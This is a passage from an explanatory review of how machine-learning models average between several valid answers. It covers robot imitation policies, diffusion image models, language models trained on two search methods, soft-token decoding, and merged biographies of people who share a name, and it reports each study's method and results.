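| 2 | 1 | 38% |
| 20 | 0.1 | 4% |
| 200 | 0.01 | 0.4% |

The policy can reduce this share by moving the gap towards the edge of the bell curve, but then it rarely takes one of the routes. With $L = 2$, a gap from 2 to 3 contains only about 2% of the noise, but the robot goes right only about once in 740 attempts. A smooth policy can therefore avoid the obstacle by collapsing to one mode.

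The general result covers any number of modes. If $N$ modes each have a probability above $\tau$, the share $B$ of actions outside all modes satisfies

$$L\,B \;\ge\; (N-1)\,\frac{\Delta}{2}\,\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$ is the point on the standard bell curve with probability $\tau$ to its left, and $\varphi$ is the height of the curve there. Suppose each mode should get more than 1% of the actions and no more than 1% should fall outside the modes. Then $L/\Delta$ must be at least 1.3 for two modes and at least 20 for sixteen.

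### Simulated routes and a surgical robot

Datres and colleagues tested the argument on four navigation tasks with 1,000 demonstrations each. The policy received one picture of the scene and had to output a complete path of 60 points, with no chance to correct it later. The table gives success rates, the ratio $L/\Delta$ that the bound requires under the 1% limits above, and the ratio the researchers measured for flow:

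| Task | Valid routes | Regression | Flow | Diffusion | Ratio required | Ratio measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 0% | 94% | 100% | 1.3 | 7.9 |
| Sequential | 4 | 0% | 91% | 89% | 4.0 | 17.7 |
| Radial | 16 | 0% | 49% | 44% | 20 | 2.6 |
| Corridor | 16 | 0% | 44% | 41% | 20 | 1.7 |

Regression predicted an averaged path every time. Flow and diffusion found at least 95% of the valid routes on every task, so mode collapse doesn't explain their failures on the last two. The measured ratios fit the smoothness argument, although they come from a sample of noise values and may be too low.

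The researchers also followed straight lines between noise values that led to different routes. On the two tasks with sixteen routes, roughly half the points along these lines produced invalid paths, compared with almost none on the other two tasks. This measures how wide the gaps are but doesn't show how often the policy lands in one. Sixteen routes in the same space are also narrower than two, so ordinary inaccuracy probably causes some of the failures.

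Training can make a policy average different routes even when it has a variable that could record which route to take. In a *conditional variational autoencoder* (CVAE), an encoder compresses the demonstrated action into a short code, and a decoder reconstructs the action from the observation and the code. No demonstration is available when the robot acts, so the program draws the code at random. To make random codes usable, training penalises codes that stray from a standard random distribution. In effect, this penalises information about the action in the code, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

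Telling two equally common routes apart takes 1 bit. If the penalty for using that bit exceeds the improvement it brings, training leaves the code empty and the decoder blends the routes. On the two-route task, success fell from 97% at $\beta = 0.01$ to 17% at 0.31 and zero at 0.62. With four routes, it fell from 94% at 0.01 to zero at 0.04. Datres and colleagues note that ACT, an existing policy of this type, sets $\beta$ to 10 by default, and they expect that setting to produce a single mode.

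They also ran a test on a physical surgical robot. It had to grasp bowel tissue in a model abdomen, where two safe areas lay on either side of a sensitive one. The 90 demonstrations used each safe area 45 times. Each policy then had 20 attempts:

| Policy | Successes | Grasps in the sensitive area | Safe areas used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0 | 20 | None |
| Flow | 19 | 1 | Both |
| CVAE | 17 | 2 | Both |
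| Sinkhorn autoencoder | 17 | 2 | One |

The Sinkhorn autoencoder, a relative of the CVAE, collapsed to one side during training but still did as well as the CVAE. A policy judged only on completing this task can drop one correct answer with little loss in performance, but it fails every time if it averages the two.

### Futures and actions from different modes

Training can also mix modes by pairing the wrong examples. *GE-Act 2.0* (AgiBot Research Team, 2026) describes a robot system in which a planner generates images of how the scene might develop, and an *inverse dynamics model* infers the action that would lead there. The team trains the two parts separately and then together. In the joint stage, the inverse dynamics model infers an action from a generated future, and the training penalty compares that action with the recorded one.

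Suppose the recording shows the robot approaching from the right, but the planner generates an approach from the left. Both approaches are correct, but pairing the generated future with the recorded action trains the model to output an action for the right-hand approach when the plan shows the left-hand one. The team calls this mismatch the *validity gap*. Even a perfect planner wouldn't close it, because it would still draw its future independently of the recording. With two equally common approaches, half of all pairs would be mismatched.

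The team built a small artificial system to isolate the effect. Futures came in four modes, and each mode determined an action near +1 or −1. But during joint training, each mode appeared with +1 half the time and −1 the other half. A model trained with squared error therefore learned to output about 0 for every mode, at least in the one training run the team shows. A model that can represent both actions could still produce either one, but which one it produced would no longer depend on the future it received.

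The proposed remedy is to generate several futures for each recording and train on one to which the inverse dynamics model gives nearly the same response as to the recorded future. This restored both actions in the artificial system. On a real robot, successful pickups of a small block rose from 3 to 10 in 25 trials, and those in a scene with four objects rose from 9 to 15 in 40. The robot trials didn't count mismatched modes, so *GE-Act 2.0* doesn't establish that fewer mixtures caused the improvement.

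### How often does averaging hurt on common benchmarks?

The tests so far used tasks built around a choice between modes. Many researchers also credited generative policies' success on ordinary benchmarks to their ability to handle several modes. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues dispute this in *Much Ado About Noising* (2025), arguing that earlier comparisons gave generative policies more modern networks than regression policies. In their own comparison, both used the same network, and the regression policy received zeros in place of noise.

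Across 28 benchmarks, flow beat regression by more than 5% on only a few tasks. Those tasks, such as hanging up a tool, required high precision. Flow and regression did not differ substantially on Push-T, a block-pushing task that researchers had long treated as having two modes. In Push-T, the robot pushes a T-shaped block into position.

Pan and colleagues then looked for modes in the flow policy itself. They sampled many actions in situations where two modes seemed most likely, such as a position in Push-T from which left and right are equally good. The actions formed a single cluster each time, and in Push-T they all went to the same side. Next, the researchers replaced each sampled action with the mean of 64 samples, which should have caused frequent failures if the policy had learned separate modes. Success fell only from 97% to 95% on Push-T, from 99% to 97% on a kitchen task and from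 80% to 76% on hanging the tool.

In another test, they replaced the human demonstrations of tool hanging with recordings of a policy that always acts the same way in the same state, so no state had two recorded answers. Flow still beat regression, by 72% to 64%, compared with 78% to 58% on the human data. Having more than one recorded answer therefore can't explain all of flow's advantage. But the gap shrank from 20 points to 8, so variation in the human data may explain part of it. The new recordings may also have been easier to imitate for other reasons.

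To find the source of the remaining advantage, the researchers built a policy that makes two predictions and draws no random numbers when it acts. Its network learns two tasks, both by squared error:

1. Predict the action from the observation alone.
2. Predict the action from the observation and a slightly noisy copy of the correct action.

When the robot acts, the network's first prediction, scaled down slightly, replaces the noisy copy. On LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, this policy averaged 92.7% over four groups of tasks, compared with 92.5% for flow and 90.6% for plain regression. Training with noise but no second step did no better than plain regression, and adding a second step without noise did worse. Pan and colleagues found that flow and the two-step policy stay closer to what an expert would do after the robot has drifted off course, but the researchers don't know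 why.

The two-step policy's success doesn't by itself prove that the data have only one mode, because the second step can turn an average of two modes back into one of them. Suppose 55% of demonstrations pass the obstacle at +1 and 45% at −1, so the first prediction is 0.1. A perfectly trained second step would treat this as a noisy copy of +1 and return almost exactly +1. Only an even split would leave the prediction at 0. A real network is never trained on such an input and may respond differently. The tests that sampled and averaged actions are therefore better evidence about modes.

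Pan and colleagues attribute the missing modes to sparse data. Each observation consists of many numbers, and there are few demonstrations, so conflicting actions rarely occur in nearly the same situation. The network can learn to go left from one position and right from a slightly different one. In the kitchen task, regression completed the chores in about as many orders as flow did, because small differences in the scene determined the order.

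The results of Datres and colleagues largely agree. They developed a way to estimate how many modes the next few actions have in a given situation. It gave almost exactly the right number on their four navigation tasks. The table sets the estimates for ten actions ahead beside the policies' results at the end of training:

| Dataset | Estimated modes | Regression | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 1.01 | 94% | 92% |
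| Meta-World (50 tasks) | 1.04 | 58% | 34% |
| Push-T (overlap with target) | 1.07 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Two-block pushing (goals out of 2) | 1.14 | 1.99 | 0.47 |
| Kitchen (chores out of 4) | 1.14 | 2.76 | 2.53 |
| Tissue grasping | 1.47 | 0% | 95% |

Flow had reached 1.61 goals on two-block pushing before its performance collapsed later in training. The kitchen result also supports the point about networks. Shafiullah and colleagues' regression baseline, an older and simpler network, completed no chores after training on the same 566 demonstrations.

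The estimated number of modes is an average over many moments, so rare forks could barely change it. If 5% of situations offered two options and the rest offered one, the estimate would be 1.05, but a robot that failed at every fork might never finish a task. The success rates are therefore stronger evidence than the mode counts. Regression does well on most of these benchmarks, so any forks they contain seldom stop it. In the tissue task, by contrast, each observation had only four numbers and every demonstration involved the same choice. Pan and colleagues leave open how often several modes occur when one policy learns many tasks.

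### Images between two modes

Image generators can also produce samples between modes. Aithal, Maini and colleagues named this *mode interpolation* in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024). They trained a diffusion model on single numbers drawn from three narrow, separate Gaussians. Some generated numbers fell between neighbouring Gaussians, where the training data had almost none. This happened less often when there was more training data or the modes were further apart.

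The cause is a jump that a network finds hard to learn. At each step, a diffusion model estimates the clean value behind a noisy one. With two equally common values, −1 and +1, and noise of standard deviation $s$, the best estimate for a noisy value $x$ is

$$\tanh\!\left(\frac{x}{s^2}\right)$$

With $s = 1$, this curve rises gently, but with $s = 0.1$, near the end of the process, it jumps from −0.76 to +0.76 as $x$ moves from −0.01 to 0.01. A network tends to smooth out such a jump, so some samples near the middle never move all the way to either mode.

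Datres and colleagues' later theorem applies here too, because it covers any smooth function from Gaussian noise to outputs, including images. It is consistent with the finding about distance. For a fixed $L$, a larger $\Delta$ means a wider gap, but a model trained on distant modes can learn a steeper function. Distant modes also separate while there is still a lot of noise, which leaves more steps for a sample to move out of the middle.

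Aithal and colleagues found a related error in simple drawings. Each training image contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, but some generated images contained two of the same shape. Such a drawing can be a blended answer, unlike a number between two Gaussians, because each of its shapes could appear in some valid image but no valid image contains them all.

They also proposed a way to detect these samples. A diffusion model's estimate of the finished output usually settles over the last steps, but for samples between modes it keeps changing. On artificial data, rejecting samples whose estimates varied too much removed over 95% of the invalid ones and kept 96% of the valid ones. How useful this filter is depends on how common the errors are. If 1% of samples were invalid, it would reduce them to about 0.05% of the remaining samples, but about four in five of the rejected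 samples would be valid.

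## Experiments: language models taught or fed several strategies at once

An autoregressive model that fits its training data exactly never blends two strategies, but real models fit only approximately. Researchers can test whether the difference matters by training a model on two strategies that a program can tell apart, then checking every step the model writes. Li and colleagues did this with breadth-first and depth-first search.

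### A search that a program can follow

Each of their problems gives a starting inventory of resources, rules for converting some resources into others, and a goal. In one problem, the inventory is one unit each of B, D and E, and the goal is one unit of H. The ten rules include D → C, B → G, G → A and A → H. The model has to write out a search through the possible inventories, called *states*, and then a plan that reaches the goal.

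To *expand* a state, the model lists every state that one rule can turn it into. Three rules apply at the start, which gives states 1, 2 and 3. Both search methods expand state 1 next, which adds states 4 and 5. Breadth-first search then goes back to state 2, while depth-first search continues to state 4. One trained model chose state 4 and found the plan D → C, B → G, G → A, A → H. The plan works, although its first conversion is unnecessary.

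The model must also record whether each state it reaches is new or a duplicate of an earlier one. Late in this example, the rule A → G leads back to state 4, so the correct entry is "duplicate". A program checks the whole search record and carries out the plan, and an answer counts as correct only if both are valid.

### Training with and without labels

Li and colleagues trained four copies of Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on the same 20,000 problems, using about 600 million tokens for each copy. Two copies each learned from only one method. The other two learned from both solutions to every problem, and one of these also received a label naming the method.

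| Training solutions | Correct answers, out of 1,000 problems | Both methods within eight samples, out of 200 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first only | 98.8% | 0 |
| Depth-first only | 97.7% | 0 |
| Both, without labels | 99.2% | 189 |
| Both, with labels | 98.5% | 189 |

Without labels, the model produced a correct solution of each kind on 94.5% of the problems. The labelled model did no better, even with four samples under each label. Learning two methods didn't noticeably slow training. After 200 million tokens, the unlabelled model solved 79.8% of the harder problems, compared with 71.6% for the breadth-first model and 86.6% for the depth-first one.

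The model trained with labels still gave 979 correct answers out of 1,000 when the researchers removed the label. Of those answers, 960 were breadth-first, 19 fitted both methods and none were purely depth-first. Training with labels does not directly constrain what a model does without one, and Li and colleagues did not investigate why this model settled on breadth-first search.

They also trained models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on up to 40,000 unlabelled solutions. With all 40,000 solutions, the smallest model reached 84.1% accuracy after five passes, and the others reached at least 98.0%. The larger models used the two methods about equally often in their correct answers.

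### Replaying the search

High accuracy doesn't rule out switching between methods, so Li and colleagues replayed the traces. At many expansions, both methods would choose the same state, so the model's choice doesn't show which method it was following. Where the methods would choose different states, a program recorded which one the model's choice matched. A trace needs at least two such choices to reveal a switch, and it counts as switched if it contains choices matching each method. The main count stops at the first error, because after that the trace no longer describes a valid search.

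The unlabelled model never switched before its first error at any stage of training:

| Training tokens | Correct answers | Traces that could reveal a switch | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 37.4% | 819 | 0 |
| 200 million | 86.2% | 946 | 0 |
| 300 million | 94.8% | 952 | 0 |
| 400 million | 93.4% | 959 | 0 |
| 500 million | 98.1% | 957 | 0 |
| 600 million | 99.2% | 955 | 0 |

The first row is the most informative, because the model kept to one method even when most of its answers were wrong. There were no switches in 955 traces, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.4% at 95% confidence.

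Counting switches after the first error added one at 400 million tokens and one at 500 million. The model trained only on depth-first solutions also produced one switch at each of three checkpoints, one of them before its first error. Its training examples contained no breadth-first solutions, so an occasional choice that matches breadth-first search isn't good evidence of blending.

A looser check on the models of different sizes found more switches early in training. This check follows the search as the model wrote it, including any errors. After one pass through the data, 43 of 4,000 traces contained both methods, but after five passes only one did. The early models answered at most 46% of problems correctly, so some of the 43 may be disordered searches. No single-method models were trained on the same schedule for comparison.

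### Confusing new states with old ones

Most first errors were record-keeping mistakes, in which the model marked a duplicate state as new or a new state as a duplicate. At 100 million tokens, these mistakes made up 90% of the unlabelled model's first errors. They also made up 83% of first errors in the breadth-first model and 89% in the depth-first one, so training on two methods wasn't necessary to cause them.

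Mixed training may have made the problem worse at first. At 100 million tokens, the unlabelled model confused new and old 185 times per 10,000 states, the breadth-first model 155 times and the depth-first model 88 times. By 200 million tokens, these rates had fallen to 11, 9 and 17 respectively, and by the end of training the unlabelled model's rate was below 1.

To test how much these errors matter, Li and colleagues took 767 failed traces from models of the four sizes and rewound each to just before the mistake. When the models continued without help, 16.5% of the new attempts had both a valid search and a valid plan. Telling the models only whether the next state was new or a duplicate raised this to 44.5%, and supplying the whole line raised it to 45.4%. Without help, 87% of the plans were correct, so the errors mostly affected the search record.

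The team then studied ordinary worked answers from two larger models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on graduate- and expert-level academic questions. A third model located errors in the failed answers and wrote corrections. Correcting a single step raised the share of correct final answers by 3.8 percentage points across 2,478 error sites. The researchers did not sort these errors by strategy, so the experiment doesn't show whether any were blends.

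### Limits of the search experiment

A model can switch between search methods and still give a correct answer. Any legal order of expansion passes the replay, and two switched traces in the looser check ended in a correct plan. A mixed search that works does not count as a blended answer under the three-part test. The experiment therefore measures how consistently a model follows a method, and the mixtures it tests for are less harmful than those in the binary search.

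The two methods also separate early and completely. In the example above, the third expansion already shows which one the model is using, and the prefix posterior then puts almost all its probability on that method. Written proofs or essays, by contrast, may share long openings, and an author can reasonably change strategy halfway through. Li and colleagues list this difference among their limitations, and note that they compared the four training conditions on only one model size, with one training run each.

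They used nucleus sampling at 0.95, which may have hidden small leaks because it would remove a 1% leak every time. Unrestricted sampling from the same model could reveal switches that this test couldn't.

### When a model favours one method per problem

In *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025) taught models the same two search methods and got a less balanced result. Their task was Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 10, 10, 4 and 6 can reach 16 with (10 × 10 − 4) ÷ 6. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 163,000 problems, of which about 97,000 had a depth-first solution and 65,000 a breadth-first one.

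They then sampled many attempts at each test problem and calculated the share that used breadth-first search. On many problems, nearly all attempts used the same method. Training on equal numbers of examples of each method reduced this imbalance, but many problems remained heavily one-sided.

This is a disadvantage when the favoured method can't solve the problem. Both searches in Countdown skip branches that look unpromising, so some problems are solvable by only one of them. If a model almost always uses the other, more attempts barely help.

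The proposed remedy, *mode-conditioning*, tells the model which strategy to use and divides the attempts equally between strategies. This can be done by training a separate model for each strategy, or by training a single model with a short prefix that names the strategy, similar to the labels in the search experiment. Set-supervised fine-tuning, another method for preserving different lines of reasoning, changes the training objective instead.

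Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the chances that one attempt succeeds with each strategy. With $k$ attempts divided equally, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p_1)^{k/2}(1-p_2)^{k/2}$$

If the model itself picks the first strategy with probability $w$ on each attempt, the chance is

$$1 - \big(1 - w\,p_1 - (1-w)\,p_2\big)^k$$

Suppose only breadth-first search can solve a problem, and it succeeds in 5% of attempts. For 100 attempts, the formulas give:

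| How the model divides its attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Breadth-first 1% of the time | 4.9% |
| Breadth-first 50% of the time, at random | 92.0% |
| Exactly 50 attempts with each method | 92.3% |

Wu and colleagues prove that the fixed division always beats an even random one when the two success rates differ. In this example, though, nearly all of the gain comes from correcting the imbalance.

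On Countdown, using separate models raised the success rate at 1,024 attempts by up to 8% on ordinary problems and by up to 20% on problems selected because one of the two methods almost never solves them. As a control, the researchers split the training data into two random groups, which sometimes helped too, but never more than splitting it by method.

### Pooling solutions from two teachers

Wu and colleagues also tested mode-conditioning on solutions written by stronger models, called teachers, which developers often use as training data. In their first maths experiment, the teachers were DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Training on both sets of solutions was no more effective than training on the better teacher's solutions alone, and sometimes less. When a prefix named the teacher, the model learned from both. The gains over standard training reached 10% for the smallest Qwen model and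 15% for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model.

The pattern was similar for long solutions to competition problems. A conditioned model needed 256 attempts to match a standard model's results with 1,024. One model with prefixes generally did better than two separate models on maths, probably because both strategies rely on the same mathematical knowledge, but separate models did better on Countdown.

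Mode-conditioning can also work without labels. The researchers computed how each training example would change the model's parameters and grouped examples with similar effects. The groups matched the two teachers almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 98.7%. On a large maths dataset with no known division into strategies, grouping examples this way improved results by up to 10%.

These findings are evidence of mode collapse more than of blending. A model that solves a problem depth-first in 99 of 100 attempts underuses the other strategy, but each attempt may still follow a single strategy throughout. Wu and colleagues did not count attempts that mixed the two methods.

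First-attempt accuracy provides some indirect evidence about how often blending causes wrong answers. A model trained only on breadth-first solutions has no depth-first solutions to mix in, so if blends had spoiled many of the standard model's answers, the separate models should have been clearly more accurate. On Countdown, their accuracy was about the same or slightly lower. However, each separate model had seen only part of the data, which could have cancelled out a small benefit.

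The disappointing results from pooled teachers are harder to interpret. The model may have learned two styles of solution less well because they interfered with each other during training, or it may have started solutions in one style and continued them in the other. Both explanations are consistent with the overall accuracy, and nobody went through the maths solutions step by step.

### Why the two experiments differ

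Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Li and colleagues counted a problem as covered if eight samples included at least one correct solution of each kind. If every answer is correct and a model uses breadth-first search with probability $w$, the chance of this is

$$1 - w^8 - (1-w)^8$$

An even split would give 99% coverage, but a 70/30 split would still give 94%, close to the measured 94.5%, so coverage doesn't prove that the model was evenly balanced. A 95/5 split would give only 34%, so the extreme preferences seen on Countdown can't have been the usual case.

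The training data probably explain more. Li and colleagues gave the model both solutions to every problem, so nothing about a problem indicated which method to use. In Countdown, each problem came with roughly one solution, and Wu and colleagues kept only successful searches. Suppose they tried both methods equally often on a certain kind of problem, and breadth-first search solved it 40% of the time and depth-first search 2% of the time. About 95% of the solutions they kept would be breadth-first. A model that learned these data perfectly would also strongly favour breadth-first search on these problems. Balancing the two methods across the whole dataset wouldn't remove this link between problem and method.

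On problems that only one method can solve, a perfect model would at least favour that method. Mode-conditioning produced large gains on these problems, which suggests that the trained models often favoured the wrong method. With a single solution per problem, a model may rely on accidental features of the numbers.

The experiments also used different model families and tasks, and Li and colleagues' searches didn't skip any branches, promising or not. Training the Countdown models on both methods' solutions to every problem that both can solve would show how much the pairing matters. Replaying the Countdown traces would show whether the models ever changed method partway.

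### Several tasks in one prediction

A model can have several answers available even when its output is consistent. Before the first step that distinguishes two strategies, a well-trained model has to give probability to both. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, produced this situation by mixing examples in the prompt. One prompt contained 80 sums in random order, with 20 answers each in digits, English, French and Spanish, followed by 91 + 83 with no answer.

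Llama-3 70B assigned probabilities of 0.52, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.11 to the four correct versions of the answer. Xiong and colleagues call this *task superposition*. They also found it in GPT-3.5 and Qwen-1.5 72B, and on other sets of tasks, such as naming a country's capital or its continent. The models' probabilities didn't exactly match the proportions in the prompt. GPT-3.5, for example, was strongly biased toward naming the capital.

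A model doesn't need training on mixed prompts to split its probability between the answers to two tasks. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on prompts that each contained a single task, such as copying the second character of a string or copying the sixth. When they later gave it a prompt with equal numbers of examples of those two tasks, it assigned about half of the probability to each answer.

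The models also appear to combine the tasks internally. From Llama-3 8B, the researchers extracted a *task vector*, a list of numbers that represents the task the model infers from its examples. Vectors from mixed prompts lay between the vectors for the separate tasks. When the researchers inserted an average of two task vectors into the network, the model assigned probability to both answers, but it also assigned more to irrelevant answers than it did with a mixed prompt.

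Superposition in the next-token prediction could lead to a blended answer if it persisted after the first word. For 174, a model might start in French with "cent" and finish in Spanish with "setenta y cuatro". According to Xiong and colleagues, models instead tend to settle on one task once they have written the first token, which they call *generation collapse*. The prefix posterior predicts this, since the first token usually reveals the task. Xiong and colleagues describe the collapse as a limitation of current decoding, but they do not measure how often it happens. They also group all outputs that fit none of the tasks under "other", so a mixture of languages would be counted together with a wrong sum.

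### Feeding an average back into the model

Normally, a language model samples one token and has to continue from that choice. *Soft Thinking* is a decoding method meant to keep the alternatives available while the model reasons. It replaces the sampled token with a soft token, the same kind of probability-weighted average that CoDiLA passes to its small model. This input averages several options, like the robot's steering command between two routes. The method's supporters hoped that a model could use soft tokens to follow several lines of reasoning at once.

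Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found little sign of this in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. They used the *logit lens*, which decodes a network's intermediate layers into token probabilities. Uncertainty fell from layer to layer almost identically with averaged inputs and ordinary tokens. They also replaced single averaged inputs with the most likely token. The internal states before and after this change had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

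There was often little to average. The mean entropy of the weights was 0.18 nats, about that of a 95/5 split between two tokens. When the weights were more evenly spread, they mostly covered alternatives such as different punctuation marks or prepositions, not different ways to solve the problem.

*The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models* (Backour, 2026) tested averages that were deliberately spread across several words. One input was half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky", followed by a question about its colour. A model that preserved the mixture would answer "red" with a probability of 50%. Across several such triples and wordings, the answer matching the half-weighted word had an average probability of 99.5%.

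Part of this collapse comes from training. Backour scored how well networks preserve mixtures of two words, with 1 for perfect preservation and 0 for a sudden jump from one word to the other at equal weights. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 0.13 after training and 0.61 with random weights. The 0.8-billion-parameter version preserved mixtures better, scoring 0.63 after training and 0.82 with random weights. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found a related effect in Pythia-1B, whose last layers became steadily more decisive about mixed inputs during training.

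### Why small differences grow

Backour also shows that a mixture can collapse even in a network that preserves averages perfectly, because the output of each step becomes the input of the next. Suppose the input is a mixture of two tokens, $A$ and $B$, with weight $w$ on $A$. Write the imbalance as $u = 2w - 1$, so that 0 is an even mixture and 1 is pure $A$. Let $\Delta_A$ be the log-odds of $A$ over $B$ as the next token after pure $A$, and $\Delta_B$ the same log-odds after pure $B$. Define

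$$L = \frac{\Delta_A - \Delta_B}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{\Delta_A + \Delta_B}{2}$$

If the network averages its scores exactly, the log-odds after the mixture are $w\Delta_A + (1-w)\Delta_B = b + Lu$. Converting them back into probabilities gives the next imbalance:

$$u_{\text{next}} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{b + L u}{2}\right)$$

When $b = 0$, neither token has an overall advantage. Near an even mixture, each step then multiplies the imbalance by about $L/2$, so the imbalance grows if $L$ is above 2 and shrinks if it is below 2. When $L$ is 2, each token favours itself over its rival by about 7.4 to 1.

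With $L = 4$, a 55/45 mixture becomes 60/40 after one step and 97/3 after five. With $L = 1$, it becomes 50.2/49.8 after five steps. So $L = 1$ doesn't preserve the mixture either. Mixtures of 70/30 and 30/70 also end up close to even, so the model can no longer distinguish them.

Backour measured $L$ in Qwen3.5-4B and a Gemma 4 model over 50 steps for each of 1,000 items, updating the two tokens as each branch of the text continued. $L$ was mostly above 2, and mixtures that started nearly even quickly moved towards one side or the other. Dividing the scores by a higher temperature lowers $L$ but only exchanges one kind of collapse for the other. For a mixture of $K$ tokens, Backour proves that an exact correction can require at least $K - 1$ numbers that change with the context.

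This collapse protects against some blends because the model soon continues as if it had received a single token, but it also removes the advantage averaged inputs were meant to provide. Backour studied short questions and mostly pairs of words, so the measurements don't show what happens to two complete strategies over a long solution.

### Models that do keep several paths open

Training a model to reason with continuous inputs can give a different result. The training method *Coconut* feeds the network's last internal state back as the next input, without converting it into a token. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested it on logic puzzles with made-up words. In one puzzle, every dax is a wug, every wug is a blicket and Rex is a dax, and the model has to decide whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. A model can solve such puzzles by following several chains of statements at once.

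When the method was applied to four language models that had already learned ordinary text, removing the continuous steps at test time lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. The internal states already favoured the final answer at the first step, so the models had learned a shortcut and relied little on the continuous steps.

Small models trained from scratch with continuous steps did rely on them. A two-layer model solved 94.5% of a simplified version of the puzzles with the steps and 13.8% without them. Partway through, its internal state put the most weight on the correct next item but also substantial weight on other reachable items. Width mattered more than depth. Among models with about 15 million parameters, a wide two-layer model solved 96%, while a narrow twelve-layer one solved 72%.

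*Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) explains how such a model can learn to keep several paths even when each training example shows only one. The paper's model must decide which of two nodes in a graph is reachable from a starting node. Each continuous step holds a weighted mixture of the nodes reached so far. To extend the mixture, the model finds connections that start at those nodes and adds the nodes they lead to. A number $\mu$ measures how strongly the model attends to these connections.

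If $\mu$ is zero, the model ignores the structure of the graph. If $\mu$ is very large, nodes with many incoming connections dominate the mixture and the correct path may disappear. In a simplified version of the network, Zhu and colleagues derive how training changes $\mu$:

$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} \propto d^* - F(\mu)$$

Here $d^*$ is the number of connections from the reached nodes to the next node on the demonstrated path, and $F(\mu)$ is the average of the same count over the model's own predictions. As $\mu$ rises, the model gives more weight to well-connected nodes, so $F(\mu)$ rises too. $\mu$ stops growing when $F(\mu)$ equals $d^*$, which happens at a finite $\mu$ unless the demonstrated node is among the best connected. At that finite $\mu$, several nodes keep comparable weights.

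In the experiment, a two-layer model trained this way reached 96.2% accuracy, and the attention strength levelled off as predicted. The model uses the mixture to choose one node and outputs only that node, so the mixture isn't a blended answer. The result applies to small networks and a task where keeping every reachable node is the right method, so it doesn't show that a large language model could hold two proofs in the same way.

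Averaging whole solutions can also be harmless. In *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 maths questions, each with two correct worked solutions, and fed a model the midpoint of the two at every position. The model answered 99.99% of the questions correctly. When the second solution came from a different question, accuracy fell to 44%, so the model was sensitive to what the average contained. But the two solutions always had the same number of steps and the same number of tokens in each step. Many pairs may therefore have differed only in details, such as the order of the numbers in a multiplication, so the test provides little evidence about solutions that use different strategies.

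Kim and colleagues also trained small models on several correct solutions per question. With an existing method that compresses the reasoning into a few continuous steps, this training raised the chance of finding a correct answer within 512 attempts from 28.4% to 37.0% on harder problems, but hardly changed it on arithmetic. Accuracy on a single attempt fell slightly, from 29.0% to 27.4% on arithmetic and from 3.8% to 3.5% on harder problems.

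Their own method learns a distribution of compressed solutions and draws a new solution for each attempt. Adding averages of two correct solutions to its training data raised the success rate within 512 attempts from 52.6% to 54.7% on arithmetic and from 36.2% to 39.8% on harder problems. The averaging affects only the compressed reasoning. The system then switches off the weights that training added for the reasoning, and the original language model writes the answer one token at a time, so each token can still depend on the ones before it.

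## Observation: true statements merged into a false account

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the modes in advance. In everyday use, modes can arise by accident, for example when two people share a name. When asked for a biography of Dick Hanley, the language model Llama 2 13B described a man who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. According to Wikipedia, the birth year belongs to a swimmer and the year of death to an American football figure of the same name.

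In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) built AmbigBio, a collection of 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by an average of 4.6 people. For each name, a search program retrieved five short Wikipedia passages, and a model had to write a biography from those passages alone. The passages kept titles such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", so the models had a way to tell the people apart.

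When several people share a name, a correct response could describe one of them or give each a separate biography. One response about Joseph F. Smith gave separate biographies of a church president born in 1838 and a congressman born in 1920. A response about John Hemming instead combined three people, introducing him as an explorer and historian of the Incas, then giving him the school of a second John Hemming and the physics degree of a third.

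### Why checking each claim misses the error

A widely used measure called FActScore splits a text into short claims and checks each one against a source such as Wikipedia. If $A$ is the set of claims and $C$ is the whole source, the score is the share of claims that the source supports:

$$\text{FActScore} = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a \in A} \mathbf{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

Any page may support any claim, so the Hanley and Hemming biographies both score 100%. Chiang and Lee's corrected version, D-FActScore, adds two steps:

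1. Put claims in the same group if a reader without outside knowledge would think they describe the same person.
2. For each group $A_i$, find the real person whose page $C_i^*$ supports the most claims, and check the whole group against that page alone.

$$\text{D-FActScore} = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_i \sum_{a \in A_i} \mathbf{1}[\,C_i^* \text{ supports } a\,]$$

Suppose a biography seems to describe one man in ten claims, but six are true only of the swimmer and four only of the football figure. FActScore gives it 100% and D-FActScore gives it 60%. The Hemming biography scores 71%.

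Three hired fact-checkers applied both scores to 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would count | Real people described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

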